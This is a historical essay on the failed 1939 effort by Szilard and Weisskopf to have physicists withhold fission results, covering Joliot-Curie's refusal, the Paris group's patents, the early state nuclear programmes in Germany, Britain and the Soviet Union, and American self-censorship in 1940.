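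This was stricter than the plan in Weisskopf's telegram in that it put a named person in charge of deciding what Copenhagen could publish. It was also rather generous to Columbia, where most of the group opposed the idea. Weart believes that Bohr did not post the letter straight away, so it may have had no effect at the time.

Nearly all of these people had agreed to some form of the plan within about two weeks, mostly by telegram and word of mouth, though several thought it would probably fail. The main problem was that the French had not agreed, and in Paris Joliot-Curie was discussing Weisskopf's telegram with Halban and Kowarski. Pegram had also not yet decided about the Columbia papers.

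## Why Joliot-Curie's group refused

Weisskopf's telegram reached Paris while the group was finishing its second paper, which gave a figure for neutrons per fission. Joliot-Curie, Halban and Kowarski had to decide whether to let *Nature* print the paper as usual or ask the journal to register it and delay publication.

### The cables of 5 to 7 April

The three men answered on 5 April. They wrote that they had received Szilard's February letter but not the cable he had promised. They called the proposal of 31 March "very reasonable" but said it came too late. They had learned the previous week that Science Service, an American news agency for science, had told the press about Roberts's work on 24 February. They said a letter would follow.

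Weisskopf had left New York, so Szilard replied for him. He explained that Roberts's papers concerned delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate anyway. Columbia had so far held back its own papers because of possible misuse in Europe. Szilard asked whether Joliot-Curie would delay his papers too, or whether he thought the Americans should now publish everything.

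Joliot-Curie replied in a one-line cable that he had studied the question and favored publishing now. The first cable had three signatures, but he signed this one alone. The group sent the second paper to *Nature* on 7 April.

The dates of the last two cables are slightly uncertain. Weart first puts both Szilard's answer and the final refusal on the day after the first French cable, but then dates the final exchange to 7 April. Szilard's papers do not resolve this, because his copies of the first French cable and of his own answer are both headed 5 April and the final refusal is undated. Delime (2022), a Strasbourg doctoral thesis that draws on the copies Kowarski kept, dates the three cables to 5, 6 and 7 April. These dates fit the heading on Szilard's answer if he wrote it on the evening of the 5th, when it was already the 6th in Paris.

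Szilard's cable made it easy to refuse. He had told Joliot-Curie in February that the Americans would take his opinion very seriously, and he now offered publishing everything as one of two choices. He also left out his best argument, Blackett's assurance, cabled on 3 April, that *Nature* and the Royal Society would undoubtedly cooperate. The only new supporters he mentioned were Roberts's group in Washington.

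### Pegram's decision

Szilard cabled back that the papers waiting at the *Physical Review* would appear now that Joliot-Curie's answer had arrived. Pegram had made that decision for Columbia, and Szilard later gave a different explanation for it.

In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalls that Rabi visited the University of Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments. Rabi concluded that the results had already spread as far as Illinois and that there was no point in hiding them. But Szilard had sent Goldhaber the results himself, under a pledge of secrecy, and Goldhaber had talked to Rabi only because Rabi belonged to the Columbia group. According to Szilard, Pegram based his decision on Rabi's mistaken conclusion.

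Weart's explanation is that Pegram thought secrecy was hopeless and didn't know how many physicists Szilard and his friends had won over. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who doesn't know who has joined a secret agreement can easily mistake a member for a source of leaks.

The misunderstanding probably did not change the outcome, though. The French paper was on its way to *Nature*, so Columbia would have been hiding its rough estimate while anyone could read the Paris figure. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April but might have made the 1 April issue if nobody had held them back, so the effort probably delayed them by about two weeks.

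### The Science Service mistake

Robert Potter, a science writer who kept in touch with the Columbia physicists and shared their excitement, wrote the press release that the French complained about. His headline raised the possibility of an explosive chain reaction, and he quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility was certainly there. But he cautioned that Roberts's delayed neutrons might not be enough to sustain such a reaction.

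A second Science Service release, dated 16 March, mistakenly described the result in the first Paris note as "a confirmation of" what the Carnegie Institution had announced in February. Roberts had found only delayed neutrons, but a reader in Paris would have concluded that physicists in Washington had made the discovery first and that the important facts were already in the American newspapers.

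Weart thinks it very likely that the French had seen this second release, and presumes that it annoyed them. In a picture caption in the same article, he states as fact that they rejected Szilard's request after reading it. He cites no copy from their files, but the dates support him. The release of 16 March mentions the earlier one by its date, 24 February, and the French gave the same date in their cable. A release posted in mid-March would also have reached France by about the end of the month, in time for the French to have learned of it "last week".

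Szilard explained the error at once, but Joliot-Curie still refused, perhaps because he had other, more important reasons. But Szilard's answer also dealt only with the physics. Potter had mentioned an explosive chain reaction in a headline, which made the idea public regardless of which neutrons Roberts had measured.

Smyth gave a related explanation in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official history of the bomb project. He wrote that Joliot-Curie refused "apparently" because of one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He presumably meant a letter from Roberts's group. Delime also takes the French cable to refer to a paper by Roberts, which the journal printed on 1 April. An issue with that date could hardly have reached Paris by ship before 5 April, let alone the week before. Roberts's group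 did have an earlier letter in the journal, but the French complained about a news agency and did not mention a journal.

Smyth also lists Fermi among the physicists who stimulated the early efforts to restrict publication, although Fermi had argued against the idea from the start. Smyth was right that the French objected to something about Roberts, but he gives a single cause for the refusal and omits most of what Joliot-Curie himself wrote that month.

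### Joliot-Curie's letter of 19 April

At least one document shows how Joliot-Curie experienced the episode, although Delime writes that he left none. It is a letter he wrote to Szilard on 19 April, now in Szilard's papers in California, and it seems to be the one promised in the first cable. Joliot-Curie was replying to a letter of 7 April, in which Szilard had enclosed a note on the release of neutrons.

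Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that the request to postpone publication had embarrassed him very much, since he was certainly one of the first to understand the reasons for it. But he said that others besides the French and the people Szilard had been able to warn were working on the question. Scientific journals and the general press, in France and abroad, had also soon published articles that clearly explained what the discovery meant for energy. He gave these as the only reasons for the wording of his last cable. He supported an agreement in principle, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. He asked Szilard to pass this on to the American colleagues Szilard had contacted.

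This is the best evidence of his reasons, because he wrote it within two weeks of the decision and before anyone knew what the decision would lead to. It clearly supports two of them: he did not believe everyone would keep quiet, and he thought too much was already public. It is weaker evidence that he had no others, because if he also wanted the credit, he would have been unlikely to say so to a disappointed colleague.

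Joliot-Curie's condition was also very hard to meet. If "every laboratory" included those in Germany, an agreement that satisfied him would have defeated Szilard's purpose. If he meant only the laboratories outside the dictatorships, Szilard was much closer to getting their agreement than Joliot-Curie could have known.

Joliot-Curie enclosed the manuscript of the second paper three days before it appeared in *Nature* and apologised that it was too late to add a reference to Szilard's note. So the two laboratories exchanged manuscripts privately, as Szilard had wanted, but without keeping the work secret.

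### What the French remembered

The other reasons come from later testimony, mostly what members of the group said decades afterwards, as assembled by Weart. Some of these recollections should be read with caution. Halban in 1957 and Kowarski in 1967 testified before the Patent Compensation Board of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and their evidence supported a French claim to have been first and to have acted in good faith. Kowarski gave his longest account in interviews in 1969, after he and Halban had become bitter rivals. He even hinted in them, without evidence, that Halban's letters explained why the Germans knew so much about the work in Paris.

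In 1967 Kowarski recalled that the group heard nothing more after Szilard's letter of February and thought the idea had probably been abandoned, so "We simply published." This explains the first paper, which they sent off after four weeks without a cable, but not the second, because by then they had received a definite proposal. Delime reads the complaint in the group's cable as a defence of their conduct in March, meant to show that they had not broken any promise.

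The French doubted that everyone would keep to an untried agreement that seemed to come from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. This is a sensible guess, since Fermi's February letter had not mentioned secrecy and Szilard had no post at Columbia. On 6 April, in the middle of the exchange, Pegram wrote to Szilard to put on record that Szilard was a guest of the physics department until 1 June. Weisskopf's telegram mentioned Blackett and Dirac, but only as people he was contacting.

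Kowarski went further in 1969. He remembered telling Joliot-Curie that the only people in favour of silence belonged to the golden circle of Central European physicists, by which he meant Weisskopf, Szilard, Wigner and Teller. He thought they obviously wanted the French to lose their lead. He was also offended that Weisskopf had written to Halban and left him to pass the message on to the head of the laboratory. Halban was a friend, and nobody in Princeton seems to have realised that writing to him might cause offence. Kowarski's suspicion was wrong, since Columbia was holding back papers of its own. It may also reflect his own feelings more than those of Joliot-Curie, who was on friendly terms with Szilard and signed his refusal with warm regards. Delime describes Kowarski as having always felt shut out by the scientific establishment, particularly by its German-speaking members.

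**Priority and money.** Joliot-Curie had only just missed another discovery. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, recorded in 1964, Kowarski recalls watching him demonstrate fission with a simple and elegant experiment on 26 January 1939. When Kowarski congratulated him, Joliot-Curie answered that he was quite sure someone had already done it elsewhere, as Frisch had. When the group found fission neutrons in March, Kowarski took the paper to Le Bourget airport himself on the 8th so that it would reach London by air. The Columbia papers are dated eight days later.

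Szilard's plan would have protected the group's priority among physicists. But the French also wanted to develop nuclear power, and they later recalled fearing that they would have trouble raising money for it if others published first. A date of receipt in a journal's files would have done little to persuade a minister or a mining company. According to Delime, the group was thinking about industrial uses from the end of March, so it already had this motive when the telegram came, although neither the cables nor the letter of 19 April mentions it.

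**The bomb seemed far off.** The French were right about a bomb made of ordinary uranium, the kind people then had in mind. In April the theorist Francis Perrin, who was working with the group, estimated that a chain reaction would need more than fifteen tons of uranium oxide, which was too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The estimate was much less discouraging for power stations, because they could be that heavy.

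Fermi had doubted in January that a chain reaction was possible, but Halban testified in 1957 that the French group was "thoroughly convinced" of it after the first experiments. The group had also at least thought about weapons, judging by a joke from those months that Kowarski recalled in the second part of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview. The three of them were wondering whether they would win the Nobel Prize for physics or chemistry first, and someone answered that it would be the Peace Prize, because war would become impossible.

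Joliot-Curie told his colleagues that German intelligence was too good for the secrecy plan to work, and that anything the laboratories sent each other by post would soon end up in Germany. Weart reports the same fear about the Soviet Union. Leaks would have made secrecy imperfect, but not necessarily useless. A stolen manuscript might reach one office in Berlin after some months, while anyone could buy *Nature*. The French had a better argument when they added that German and Soviet physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already. Those physicists could count the neutrons released in fission themselves, even if the French published nothing.

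**Open science.** Joliot-Curie believed strongly, and no doubt sincerely, in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. Weart's source for this is a selection of Joliot-Curie's writings published in 1959. But Joliot-Curie did not appeal to this belief in April 1939. He called the plan very reasonable and agreed with its principle, which someone refusing on a point of conscience would not do. Probably the belief made him readier to accept the practical objections, and the doubt that others would comply counted most.

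### The patents of May 1939

Within a month of refusing, the group had filed three patent applications:

| Date | Title (translated) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 1939 | Devices for producing energy | A reactor based on uranium fission |
| 2 May 1939 | Methods of stabilising an energy-producing device | Control of the reaction with a material that absorbs neutrons |
| 4 May 1939 | Improvements to explosive charges | The principle of an atomic bomb |

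Delime's account of how the French group came to file for patents makes it hard to believe that Joliot-Curie, at least, was talking about open science while planning to get rich. He opposed patents at first. He was a socialist who thought it wrong to profit from his research, and the Curie laboratory traditionally left practical applications to others. Kowarski recalled that Perrin raised the idea of patenting. Perrin argued that rich companies, perhaps foreign ones, could otherwise take out patents and block further research, and that control should stay in France with a public body.

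Halban, who came from a culture in which scientists worked closely with industry, was keen on patents and did not hide that he would be happy to make money from them. Kowarski objected that patents would dirty their hands and would not work, because either the group knew too little to describe a valid invention or the invention was so important that patent law would hardly matter.

Joliot-Curie gave in on the condition that any income benefit research. The inventors handed their rights to the national research fund, the Caisse nationale de la recherche scientifique. A committee that included them was to give at least half of the money to research teams.

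On 4 May, the day of the explosives application, Joliot-Curie wrote to Union Minière, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, and four days later he went to Brussels to see its president. By 13 May they had a draft agreement for five tons of uranium oxide, and fifty more if the first trial succeeded. Nobody signed the final contract, but a little over five tons arrived in early June. This supports the recollection that the group cared about nuclear power and needed outside support for it, but it doesn't show how much these concerns influenced the group on 7 April.

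The patents also fit poorly with a purely commercial explanation for publishing. French law barred patents on inventions that were already public, so a group interested only in royalties would have had good reason to disclose as little as possible before filing. The Paris group published its neutron figure nine days before the first application. This did not endanger the patents, because a neutron count is not an invention, but it helped any competitor who wanted to design a reactor.

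The explosives patent application weakens one of the later recollections. The group described the principle of an atomic bomb in it four weeks after telling Szilard to publish. They may have expected a bomb to take many years, but they had imagined one. The application doesn't show that they wanted to build one. Perrin's argument for keeping control applied to explosives at least as much as to power stations, and Szilard had used a patent for a similar purpose in 1934.

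### Five months later

Szilard took the refusal calmly. He wrote to Joliot-Curie on 5 July that he regretted the failure to agree on a common policy. He added that, as far as he could see, nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions, and it might still be possible to stop certain kinds of publication later, as "a sort of second line of defense".

The French went on publishing that summer. At the end of August they submitted a paper on a copper sphere, 50 centimetres across and filled with wet uranium oxide, in which fission neutrons caused further fissions but the chains died out. After war broke out in September, according to Weart, scientists in France, Germany and Britain began to withhold anything on fission. The Paris group continued to file patents. The French news site Enerzine lists two more applications, dated 30 April and 1 May 1940, one on enriching the fuel and the other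 on reactor cores that are not a uniform mixture.

In April 1939 Joliot-Curie insisted that secrecy would work only if every laboratory joined. His group stopped publishing its results in September, although American physicists were still publishing freely. France was now at war, and the group's decision no longer depended on trusting strangers in New York to withhold their results too.

Szilard does not seem to have known the current French policy when he drafted another letter to Joliot-Curie on 7 April 1940, exactly a year after the refusal. He had heard that Germany was preventing publications on uranium and working on it in secret, and he asked whether the French had changed their policy too.

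## What the published results set off in 1939

The second Paris paper, which reported three to four neutrons per fission, appeared in *Nature* on Saturday, 22 April 1939. By the end of the following week, scientists had written to the German education ministry and war office, and a British minister was trying to buy uranium. Weart concludes that the French results precipitated officially supported research in Germany, Britain and perhaps the Soviet Union. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of Katja Grace's research, makes the stronger claim that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

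If that is right, the refusal in Paris to withhold results did serious harm. Whether it is right depends on what people in each country had read before they approached their governments, and the events are so close together that single days matter.

### Germany

Germany had two official efforts in 1939. One, the first Uranium Club, began at Göttingen, where Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner" that would produce energy from fission. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, writes that Hanle's superior, Georg Joos, felt it his duty to inform the authorities and wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The letter reached Abraham Esau, who headed both the national bureau of standards and the physics section of the Reich Research Council. Esau held a meeting in Berlin on 29 April, where the participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. He also banned exports of uranium compounds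 and negotiated for radium from the captured Czechoslovak mines at Joachimsthal.

Badash and colleagues trace all of this to the French paper and place Hanle's talk a few days after it appeared. That leaves one week for the journal to reach Göttingen, Hanle to give his talk, Joos to write, the ministry to pick Esau, and Esau to gather physicists in Berlin. They attribute the speed to German efficiency. But another common dating has Joos writing on 22 April, the day the paper appeared, in which case he and Hanle can hardly have seen it in print. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) puts Esau's meeting on 24 April, but this is probably a slip, since Reed agrees with Badash and colleagues on the 29th. The first Paris note, from March, seems a likelier source for Hanle's talk. It established that fission releases neutrons, which was enough to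 start a physicist thinking about a uranium burner.

The other effort began in Hamburg, where Paul Harteck, a physical chemist who advised the army on explosives, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office on Monday, 24 April. They reported that recent nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. The history site Weapons and Warfare quotes their warning that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage" over the others. In the quoted passages they refer only to the newest developments and name no paper. Badash and colleagues think Harteck and Groth were reacting to the *Nature* article, and in this case the dates just about allow it. Harteck had worked with Rutherford a few years earlier and presumably followed the British journals.

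Harteck gave a different reason in 1967. He told an interviewer that German scientists got no support for pure science, and "the War Office had the money and so we went to them". Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, finds this opportunistic but typical of the time. Schaaf (2018), in *Heisenberg, Hitler und die Bombe*, reprints the letter and warns against relying on physicists' late recollections. After the war Harteck had an obvious reason to present himself as short of money rather than eager to arm Germany. But if money was even part of his motive, he would probably have found another occasion to write. The army did not reply to his letter until 22 August.

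The army may have been interested before either letter arrived. Popp and de Klerk write that Erich Schumann, head of research at army ordnance, acted immediately after the first Paris note in March. He told his staff to collect everything published on fission, keep in close contact with the nuclear physics institutes, and prepare a new section and a test site south of Berlin. But Kant dates the collecting from Harteck's letter. If Schumann did begin in March, it was before Szilard and Weisskopf proposed their plan to the French.

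The March date is not very secure, though. Popp and de Klerk take it from a modern overview, the Max Planck Society Archive's *Übersichten zum deutschen Uranprojekt*, and they acknowledge that no internal papers of army ordnance survive. They also say the French reported several neutrons per fission in March. The French gave a number only in April, so Popp and de Klerk may have confused the March and April papers.

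On 9 June Siegfried Flügge, a theorist at Hahn's institute in Berlin, reviewed the world's fission research in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, so anyone who read German could find the whole subject in one article. He calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second and concluded that it would explode with exceptional violence. A Berlin newspaper, the *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, published a simpler version on 15 August.

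Popp and de Klerk point out that Flügge described an explosion of natural uranium, which is impossible, and that he discussed at length whether ore deposits might blow up. Frisch, by contrast, had taken the existence of uranium ore as a sign that fission released too few neutrons for the chain reaction that his Copenhagen colleague Christian Møller suggested to him.

Physicists abroad read Flügge's article as confirmation of their fears. In Germany, the head of army ordnance, Karl Becker, called a meeting with Esau and the physicist Max Planck to discuss it. Nikolaus Riehl of the Auer company, which traded in uranium, read the article and approached the army in July. But the article can't have prompted the army's new atomic physics section, which opened on 15 June, only six days after the article appeared. The army must have been planning the section for some time. Kurt Diebner, who had worked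 on the physics of explosives, headed it.

According to Popp and de Klerk, the army took full control of uranium research about ten days before the war. It drafted the Göttingen physicists who had started the first effort and took their equipment. Reed writes that the order for Esau to stop came within days of the outbreak of war. Diebner then summoned leading physicists to meetings in Berlin on 16 and 26 September, using military call-up papers instead of invitations. This second Uranium Club lasted until 1945. Its members knew that their work could lead to a bomb, but Kant stresses that it did not begin as a bomb programme.

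### Britain

The link to the French paper is clearest in Britain. George P. Thomson of Imperial College, London, and Lawrence Bragg, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, both thought the paper vitally important. They thought fission had about an even chance of providing a source of power, and considered an explosive far less likely but still worth investigating. On 26 April, four days after the paper was published, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could.

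Union Minière had only small stocks because it had recently shipped a large amount to America. Its president agreed to tell the British if anyone showed unusual interest in uranium. Thomson began experiments in London, and Mark Oliphant in Birmingham.

This was hardly a weapons programme. By September Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, believed that a bomb was impossible. Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, had urged Winston Churchill to write to the air minister with the same advice. The research nearly lapsed, but it continued because Frisch and Peierls calculated in the spring of 1940 that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235.

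Szilard's plan might not have prevented British work from starting, and he did not want to prevent it. Under the plan, a British physicist could have received the French manuscript privately and gone to the government just as Thomson did.

### The Soviet Union

Weart suggests that news of the French work may have prompted Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist in Leningrad, and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium at around this time. He relies on a biography of Kurchatov and gives no exact date for the letters, so it is impossible to tell whether they came before or after the April paper.

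Badash and colleagues are more definite that Soviet scientists reacted to the Paris results, but their evidence is thin. They cite the theorist Igor Tamm, who reportedly told a group of students that the new discovery meant someone could build a bomb that would destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. Tamm could just as easily have meant the discovery of fission itself.

Even without the results from Paris, Soviet physicists were well prepared to see that fission might produce a chain reaction. Nikolai Semenov and his colleagues in Leningrad had studied branching chain reactions in chemistry since the mid-1920s. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) says that the Soviet theorist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, independently of Szilard, and mentioned it to Peierls. It also dates an official Soviet nuclear programme from 1939,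 but doesn't identify what started the programme.

### The United States

American officials first heard about fission neutrons from Fermi, who gave the Navy a cautious talk in March, before Columbia had published anything. Three days later the director of the Naval Research Laboratory recommended paying for some of the research, and the Navy offered the Carnegie Institution $1,500. The institution turned down the money for reasons of internal policy but agreed to do the work. The Navy was less interested in explosives than in an engine that needed no oxygen and would let submarines stay submerged.

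The public learned about fission from the newspapers, and the news reached the front page of the Washington *Evening Star* on 28 January 1939. The idea of an atomic bomb was already decades old. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy had described the earth as a storehouse stuffed with explosives, and in a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells, atomic bombs destroyed the world's great cities. By 11 February 1939 the magazine *Science News Letter* was telling readers to ignore predictions that fission experiments might blow the world to bits. Badash and colleagues think this was the first article to connect fission with explosives. It appeared five weeks before anyone had published evidence of fission neutrons.

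Physicists were saying much the same in private. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, wrote to a colleague in February that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride "might very well blow itself to hell".

At the end of April the American Physical Society met in Washington, and its members argued about the bomb in front of reporters. Bohr insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could, in theory, destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. If a separation process suggested by Lars Onsager of Yale worked well, it might produce enough uranium-235 to wreck New York. Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that a yard-wide mass would tear a very large hole in the landscape, but he thought this very unlikely and called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash". Two weeks earlier, Bohr had told colleagues in Princeton that separating enough uranium-235 would take a country's entire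 efforts.

Ord notes that the *New York Times* published an article about large fission explosions on 29 April, the day of Esau's meeting in Berlin. About a week later, the newspaper's science writer, William Laurence, claimed that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles across.

None of this depended on the French figure, since Bohr was arguing from his own theory about uranium-235. It does mean that nobody could have kept the idea of a bomb secret in April 1939. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate scientist or layman that year could have known such weapons were conceivable. But physicists trust a measurement more than a sensational headline, and anyone in Berlin who dismissed Laurence's crater as nonsense would have found it much harder to dismiss a neutron count from a laboratory run by a Nobel laureate.

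### What the April paper added

Physicists had thought of a chain reaction before the April paper appeared. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each did so independently within about a week of hearing about fission. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, any nuclear physicist who read the original fission papers could see that, at least in theory, fission could release a huge explosive force. But physicists wanted some evidence before they bothered officials, and apart from Szilard's telegram about his patent, nobody seems to have approached a government until physicists at Columbia had detected neutrons from fission in March.

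The first Paris note supplied part of that evidence. It was already in print when Szilard and Weisskopf sent their telegram, so even if their campaign had succeeded completely from then on, German physicists would have known that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. That might have been enough to prompt Hanle and Joos to act, and Schumann too if he really did begin in March. Harteck and Thomson are the two most likely to have acted because of the second paper.

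If the French alone had withheld their results, the Columbia papers of 15 April would have supplied much of what was missing. They had to cross the Atlantic by ship, so they can hardly have influenced anyone in Göttingen or Hamburg by 24 April, but European physicists would have had them within a week or two. They were less encouraging than the French results because Columbia's lower figure left much less room for losing neutrons. Thomson might have given longer odds from the American result, and perhaps would not have taken it to a minister. His warning led to very little before 1940 in any case.

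The French paper therefore probably brought forward the British inquiries and Harteck's letter, by weeks if Columbia would have published anyway and by longer if not. That is much less than causing several weapons programmes. The army left Harteck's letter unanswered for four months, and the approaching war gave it its own reason to look for new weapons.

### Who else could have counted the neutrons

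If the Paris and Columbia groups had both stayed silent, the secret would have lasted only until another laboratory published a neutron count. Weart found no other group doing a similar experiment in March. But Badash and colleagues quote letters that Ernest Lawrence sent around the world from Berkeley in early February, reporting that Luis Alvarez was already looking for neutrons from fission "for obvious reasons". Both findings can be right if Alvarez's search was brief or took a different form, and neither account includes a result from it. Still, Lawrence had one of the best-equipped nuclear laboratories in the world, and he was telling his correspondents what to look for.

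Physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington were also close. They had an accelerator and had already detected the delayed neutrons, and Szilard was helping to arrange a gram of radium for them, but they had promised to withhold their results. Other laboratories with the skill to do the experiment were not interested. At the California Institute of Technology, Charles Lauritsen and William Fowler heard about fission from Oppenheimer but went on studying light elements.

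Leningrad is harder to judge. Badash and colleagues report that Kurchatov's group investigated the reactions of neutrons with uranium, but they give neither dates nor results. Weart credits several Soviet groups with working out, sometime between June 1939 and February 1940, that a reactor would run if someone found a suitable moderator. By then the groups could have taken the number of neutrons released per fission from *Nature* rather than measured it themselves. They clearly had the interest and the ability, though, and nobody had invited them to join Szilard's plan.

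The same is true of Germany. Kant notes that physicists there, including Flügge, worked out the correct explanation of fission within days of reading Hahn and Strassmann's article in January, without waiting for Meitner and Frisch's. After Esau's meeting, they also had a claim on the country's uranium and the prospect of more radium.

The pace in Paris gives a rough idea of how long the silence could have lasted. Joliot-Curie's group began its fission experiments at the end of January and had a neutron count by 7 April, about ten weeks later. A good laboratory starting from the March note would have known that there were neutrons to find and how the French had found them, so it might have had its own count by early summer. That assumes someone competent began straight away, which Weart's evidence suggests was not happening. A silence of three to six months seems a reasonable guess, and with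 luck it might have held until September, when laboratories in the countries at war stopped publishing anyway.

The secrecy campaign would also have needed the cooperation of more journals. In June Peierls wrote a paper on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He hesitated to publish it because he did not want to draw attention to such a delicate subject, but went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. Szilard did not know about the paper. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the Cambridge Philosophical Society*, which was not one of the two British journals that Weisskopf had asked Blackett to approach. It did little harm, since the German physicist Werner Heisenberg apparently had not seen it when he wrote his first report for the army that December.

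The novelist C. P. Snow, who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, wrote on the eve of the war that there was no secret to keep, because every large laboratory on earth would reach the same results. His claim was too broad for the spring of 1939, when only two groups had counted the neutrons, but a physicist in Berlin or Leningrad who made the same count would have had the answer even if no one had published it.

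## How American physicists came to censor themselves in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, fission researchers in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing, but the United States was neutral and its journals kept publishing fission papers, which German physicists could still read. On 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, the *Physical Review* published a paper by Bohr and John Wheeler of Princeton on the theory of fission. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared worldwide by early October.

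### The Briggs committee

Szilard had meanwhile turned to the American government. In July 1939 he calculated that uranium and graphite might sustain a chain reaction, and he and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy Belgian uranium from the Congo. They went to see Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it in October. Roosevelt then appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee met on 21 October and promised $6,000, mainly for graphite, but Szilard then heard nothing for months. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalls that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

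Szilard hoped that the committee would also do something about secrecy. He wrote to Briggs that for a physicist without a reputation, not publishing "means a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation. His new proposal was to supplement the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia. They had a good case, because the date of receipt that the 1939 scheme offered does little for someone who needs publications to get a job.

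The committee did not take up the idea. It met again on 27 April 1940, with Admiral Harold Bowen, the director of the Naval Research Laboratory, as an observer. The government would not impose censorship on the scientists working on uranium, but when Szilard raised secrecy, Bowen suggested that they get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves.

### Szilard's reactor paper

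By then Szilard had withheld a paper of his own. Early in 1940 he received a reprint of the last prewar Paris paper, on the copper sphere filled with wet uranium oxide. He calculated from the French figures that uranium and water came very close to sustaining a chain reaction, and concluded that replacing the water with graphite should be enough. When he asked Fermi over lunch what he had thought of the paper, Fermi said "Not much", and Szilard went home.

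In February Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a short letter and then a full paper, "Divergent Chain Reactions in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon". A chain reaction is divergent if the multiplication factor *k* is above 1. In the paper he calculated in detail how a graphite reactor would behave and found a strong possibility that one would work. He had realised the previous summer that separate lumps of uranium in graphite would work better than an even mixture, because many neutrons would slow down in the graphite between the lumps, where there is no uranium-238 to capture them. Weart thinks the paper would have greatly stimulated reactor research in other countries.

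Szilard asked the journal not to print the paper until he released it, but he also used it to put pressure on Washington. He told Einstein his position would be that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and did something about uranium. Einstein wrote to Sachs on 7 March that the work would be published unless someone held it up, and Sachs forwarded the letter to Roosevelt. The threat was odd coming from the leading advocate of secrecy, and it was partly a bluff, because the journal had already agreed to wait for his word. It helped bring about the meeting of 27 April, from which Briggs at first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi on the grounds that the subject was secret.

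John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, handled the paper like any other, accepting it on 2 April and asking for a shorter introduction. On 23 May Szilard told him that Briggs had asked for a delay on behalf of the committee. So government officials were willing to ask an author to withhold a paper, though they would not make a general rule. Szilard also warned Tate that more papers of this kind were likely to arrive, some from authors who would not ask for a delay.

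### Anderson's thesis and the graphite measurement

In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Anderson had measured how uranium absorbs neutrons, which anyone designing a reactor would need to know to calculate how many neutrons the uranium would waste. Szilard had wanted compensation for unknown young physicists like Anderson, but Weart does not mention that Anderson received any.

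That spring Anderson and Fermi used the government-funded graphite to measure carbon's absorption cross-section. Szilard's calculations depended on this number, and nobody had measured it well enough to be sure graphite would work as a moderator. Anderson and Fermi found a value of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres, roughly a hundredth of hydrogen's. In pure graphite, a slow neutron would travel an average of about 40 metres along a zigzag path before a carbon nucleus absorbed it.

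Szilard went to Fermi's office and suggested that they not make the value public. Fermi thought the idea absurd and lost his temper, and Szilard felt there was nothing more he could say. The next time Szilard dropped in, Fermi told him that Pegram had come by and thought they should not publish the value. Szilard recalled that secrecy was in effect from that point on.

A year earlier Pegram had decided that secrecy was hopeless. Neither Szilard nor Weart explains why he changed his mind, but events at the time may have influenced him. He probably made his decision in May, since Smyth says the measurement was still under way at the committee's April meeting, and Sachs reported the result to the White House on 15 May. By then Pegram had been at the meeting where Bowen told the physicists to censor themselves, and the Americans had heard that Germany had set aside a large part of the Kaiser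 Wilhelm Institute in Berlin for uranium research. Germany attacked France on 10 May.

Fermi went along with the decision, but there is no sign that he agreed with it. In March 1939 he had similarly offered to abide by a majority he thought mistaken. This time the result stayed unpublished, and German physicists, who had to rely on their own measurements, gave up on graphite.

### Turner's letter

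In January 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton reviewed the published work on fission at length. On 27 May he sent Szilard a short paper, "Atomic Energy from U238", and asked whether he should withhold it from publication. Turner argued in the paper that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission.

Turner thought the idea too speculative to do any harm, though he left the decision to others. He found it hard to see the principle behind the secrecy, since newspapers had just given so much space to the separation of uranium isotopes. His complaint was reasonable, because Szilard wanted silence about uranium-238 after physicists had openly published the experimental evidence that slow neutrons split uranium-235.

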